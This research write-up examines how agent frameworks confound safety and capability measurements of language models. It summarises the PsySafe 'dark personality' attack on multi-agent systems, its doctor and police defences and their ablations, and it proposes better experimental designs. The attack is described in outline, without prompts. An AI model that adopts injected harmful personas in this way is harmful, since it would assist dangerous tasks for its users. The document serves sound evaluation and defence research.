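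When five models answered matched questions in multiple-choice and open-ended formats, the open-ended versions scored 4.8 points higher on BBQ, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on sycophancy. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones. Map-reduce's losses may arise when the final call turns an open-ended answer back into a choice, rather than from the open-ended format itself. In that case, a framework could lower a safety score without reducing the model's tendency to behave safely.

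### Frameworks compared on the same model

Capability research has a similar confounding problem. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) points out that if one team tests model A in its best framework and another tests model B in a different one, the comparison mixes the effects of the models with those of the frameworks. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) criticises earlier work for not isolating individual design choices. Both studies measured performance, not safety, but safety researchers could use the same designs.

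Starace tested five models with each of three frameworks on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that require web searches and file reading. One framework was ReAct, another had a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a full plan before carrying it out. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% correctly with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, a gap of 28 points. For GPT-5.5, the gap between the best and worst frameworks was only 6 points. Opus was the most sensitive to the framework of the three Claude models on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the framework.

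The 28-point figure excludes many Claude runs in the two planning frameworks that were stopped by a software fault. If we count those runs as wrong answers, the gap for Opus falls to 14 points. The fault involved a tool for fetching web pages, so excluding the runs may also have removed questions that depended on the web. Assigning the framework removes confounding, but it doesn't prevent bias from runs that go missing later.

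The tools also differed. ReAct had a web browser, while the two planning frameworks had a search tool and a text editor, so any comparison with ReAct mixes the effects of structure and tools. The planning frameworks can be compared more cleanly with each other. On the easier questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 22.6% correctly when it wrote the full plan first, clearly fewer than with the planner, actor and rater.

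Orogat and colleagues varied one design feature at a time. Their test suite, MAFBench, covers nine frameworks and usually keeps the base model fixed. They found large effects:

- **Message passing:** With many agents, the success rate on coordination tasks ranged from above 90% to below 30%, depending on which agents could exchange messages.
- **Planning format:** Requiring plans in a fixed format cut the accuracy of a small model, Qwen-7B, on a commonsense test from 69.9% to 37.6%. Free-form plans raised it to 74.0%. With the fixed format, 41% of its outputs broke the format rules, so many of the errors were not failures of reasoning.
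- **Role descriptions:** Calling an agent a "data scientist" made no difference to its score on a task that involved predicting Yelp ratings, which was 41.9 out of 100 with or without the title. Adding expert instructions on how to do the work raised it to at least 96.

Given the result for role descriptions, the effect of the attack text in *PsySafe* might come mostly from its detailed instructions rather than from the character it names.

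Another comparison separated the effects of a framework's general design from those of its implementation. The researchers asked "What is 2+2?" in each framework. A direct call typically took half a second, while Concordia, a framework for social simulations, took 31 seconds. They then built a minimal framework with the same basic structure as Concordia, and it also took about half a second, so the structure was not what made Concordia slow. A safety researcher who finds that one framework is dangerous could likewise build a minimal version to see whether the danger comes from the general design.

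Most MAFBench configurations ran only once, so small differences could be noise. The study also usually kept the base model fixed, so it can't show whether architecture matters more than the model.

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) tested three models with each of two frameworks in eight scientific domains, for a total of more than 25,000 runs. The models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance in success, the domain and scope of the task for 30.1%, and the framework for 1.5%. These shares depend on how different the tested options are, and the study compared two fairly similar frameworks but three models of very different ability. The framework's small share is therefore consistent with the large effects in MAFBench.

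### Changing the trait in PsySafe

Zhang and colleagues tried to change the trait as well as measure it, using a defence they call the "doctor". Before the agents act, each one answers the dark triad questionnaire. If an agent's score is too high, the doctor, which is another agent, receives the agent's answers and system prompt and writes a new prompt. The agent then retakes the questionnaire, and the cycle repeats until its score is low enough.

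In AutoGen under the combined attack, the defence cut the average trait score on safe tasks from 85 to 44 and the process danger rate from 100% to 21.6%. On dangerous tasks, it cut the score from 83 to 41 and the danger rate from 98.4% to 26.2%.

These results are weak evidence that the trait was the cause, because the doctor rewrites the prompt that contains the hostile text. An operator might still be satisfied with the results, whatever the reason for them.

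The doctor probably did more than remove hostile text. It rewrites only system prompts, so if it had just deleted the hostile text there, the agents would still have faced the human-input attack. When Zhang and colleagues tested that attack alone on the same dangerous tasks, the agents had an average trait score of 34 and a process danger rate of 73.6%. The agents treated by the doctor had a higher average score, 41, but a much lower danger rate, 26.2%. The new prompts therefore seem to have made the agents safer in a way the questionnaire doesn't measure, perhaps by including instructions to refuse harmful requests.

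The treatment threshold of 20 that Zhang and colleagues set is also odd. AutoGen's agents averaged 31 to 33 with no attack, so the doctor would treat most ordinary agents too. The final averages of 44 and 41 are also well above the threshold, possibly because the hostile text in the human input raised the scores again.

Another defence added a "police" agent that criticises dangerous outputs. On safe tasks, the joint danger rate in the third round fell from 45% to 15%, while the trait score fell only from 85 to 80. Criticism from another agent can apparently change behaviour with little change in the trait. (If the judge also rated the police agent, however, its safe outputs would have lowered the joint rate automatically.)

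The ablations, which remove one part of the attack at a time, allow a rough test of the trait explanation. If every ablation affected danger only through the trait, and each point of trait score had the same effect, the fall in danger divided by the fall in trait score would be the same for every ablation. The table gives this ratio for AutoGen on dangerous tasks, with both falls measured from the full combined attack.

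| Change | Fall in trait score | Fall in process danger rate | Danger points per score point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the dark character | 51.6 | 59.9 | 1.2 |
| Remove the instructions that reinforce the character | 27.3 | 6.1 | 0.2 |
| Remove the examples that disguise the request | 1.0 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| Remove hostile text from system prompts only | 49.1 | 24.8 | 0.5 |
| Add the doctor | 42.1 | 72.2 | 1.7 |
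| Add the police agent | 4.7 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the reinforcing instructions and removing the disguising examples had the same effect on the danger rate, but one lowered the trait score by 27 points and the other by 1, so the ratios of the change in danger rate to the change in trait score are far from equal.

The results show that the attack text and the defences can't be treated as simple ways of raising or lowering the trait, but they don't prove that the trait has no effect. A fall of 6.1 points is only four of the 65 tasks, and a ratio based on a 1-point change in score is very imprecise. The danger rate may also rise steeply at moderate trait scores and then level off near 100%.

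### A crossed design for trait, framework and task

A better experiment would change only the trait described in the prompt. Researchers could write 20 pairs of character descriptions, matched for length, format and position in the prompt. In each pair, one character would be callous and manipulative, while the other would have traits unrelated to harm, such as a love of gardening. Both prompts would tell the agent to stay in character, and neither would tell it to do anything harmful. The *PsySafe* ablations did not replace the dark character with matched text, so removing it also made the prompt shorter and simpler.

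The researchers could test how much explicit instructions matter by having half of the dark-character prompts and half of the neutral-character prompts also tell the agent to give harmful answers. If the dark character increases danger only when this instruction is present, that would suggest the agent is obeying an order more than expressing a disposition.

The researchers would run every framework on every task with both kinds of character, using the same version of the base model and the same tools. Suppose they use four frameworks and 200 tasks, half of them safe, and randomly assign five of the 20 pairs to each task. Without the extra instruction, the experiment would need 4 × 200 × 5 × 2 = 8,000 runs, fewer than the 10,308 in *PsySafe*'s full design. Randomizing the order of the runs would prevent changes in the provider's service from affecting one condition more than another.

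Agents would answer the trait questionnaire in a separate session with the same system prompt. Otherwise the questions could change how the agents do the task, as Kocielnik and colleagues found with single models. Several sessions per prompt would give a more reliable average.

Researchers should hide each output's condition from the judge. Gringras removed traces of the configuration before a language model judged the refusals. For *PsySafe*, this would mean deleting the set phrase about dark traits and any role names or formatting that identify the framework. Gringras also found that replacing the language model with a keyword search would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. Human raters should therefore check some outputs from every condition, including the neutral one, where dangerous outputs will be rarer.

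Studies should keep failed runs in the data as a separate outcome and report results both with failures counted as unsafe and with failures excluded. On multiple-choice questions, ReAct lowered Gemini 3 Pro's safety score by 1.6 points when unreadable answers were counted as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points when they were excluded.

The main analysis can be simple. For each task k, let δₖ be the danger rate with the dark characters minus the rate with their neutral counterparts, averaged over frameworks and pairs. With K tasks, the estimated effect and its standard error are

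effect = δ̄ = (1/K) × Σ δₖ

SE = √[Σ(δₖ − δ̄)² / (K(K − 1))]

The analysis combines all the runs of a task into one number, so it is clustered by task. If the standard deviation of the effects between tasks is 30 percentage points, 200 tasks give a standard error of about 2.1 points. Repeating the calculation with pairs of characters as the clusters would show how much the result depends on the wording. The researchers should also estimate the effect separately for each framework, since an average across frameworks could hide effects in opposite directions.

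The separately measured trait scores would then help test the trait explanation. If it is correct, pairs with a larger gap in trait score should generally have a larger gap in danger. This part of the analysis is still correlational, because nobody assigned the size of the gaps. A description that strongly affects the questionnaire answers might also affect behavior on the task in other ways.

For a stronger test, researchers could change the trait by several methods, such as describing the character, showing examples of its conduct, or training the model on the character's writing. If danger rose by a similar amount per point of trait score under each method, it would be harder to argue that the wording of a particular prompt was responsible. They should also repeat the experiment with several base models, since Opus and Llama 4 reacted in opposite ways to the same framework.

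### Isolating a component of the framework

Even an experiment that assigns whole frameworks can't show *why* one is more dangerous than another, because it measures the combined effect of all their differences. AutoGen and MetaGPT, for example, differ in the number and roles of their agents, the information each agent receives and the documents it has to write. Gringras acknowledges this limit, noting that each configuration came with its own internal prompts.

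Testing every combination of components quickly increases the number of frameworks needed. Orogat and colleagues describe frameworks along five dimensions: orchestration, memory, planning, specialisation and communication. Even two options for each would make 2⁵ = 32 frameworks, and researchers couldn't build all of them because some choices rule out others. For example, if a central environment passes on every message, there are no direct links between agents to vary. Changing one feature at a time, as MAFBench does, requires fewer frameworks but can't detect interactions between features.

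Gringras used a narrower test to separate the effect of the number of calls from that of their instructions. All six models answered 300 BBQ questions through chains of four calls that differed only in how insistently they told the model to look for bias. Compared with a direct answer, the mildest chain changed accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. The most insistent chain lowered accuracy in all six, by 2.3 points (Opus) to 22.0 points (Mistral Large 2). Models more often responded that the answer could not be determined, even when the passage contained it.

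On BBQ, the instructions evidently mattered more than the number of calls. This wasn't true in a similar test on TruthfulQA, where the mildest chain alone raised Llama 4's accuracy by 10 points.

Researchers could use the same approach to test whether MetaGPT's document formats explain its low danger rates in *PsySafe*. They would keep the agents, their order and the attack the same, and change only whether the agents must write formal product documents. In both versions, the judge would also have to read the engineer's code, which the judge in *PsySafe* did not see.
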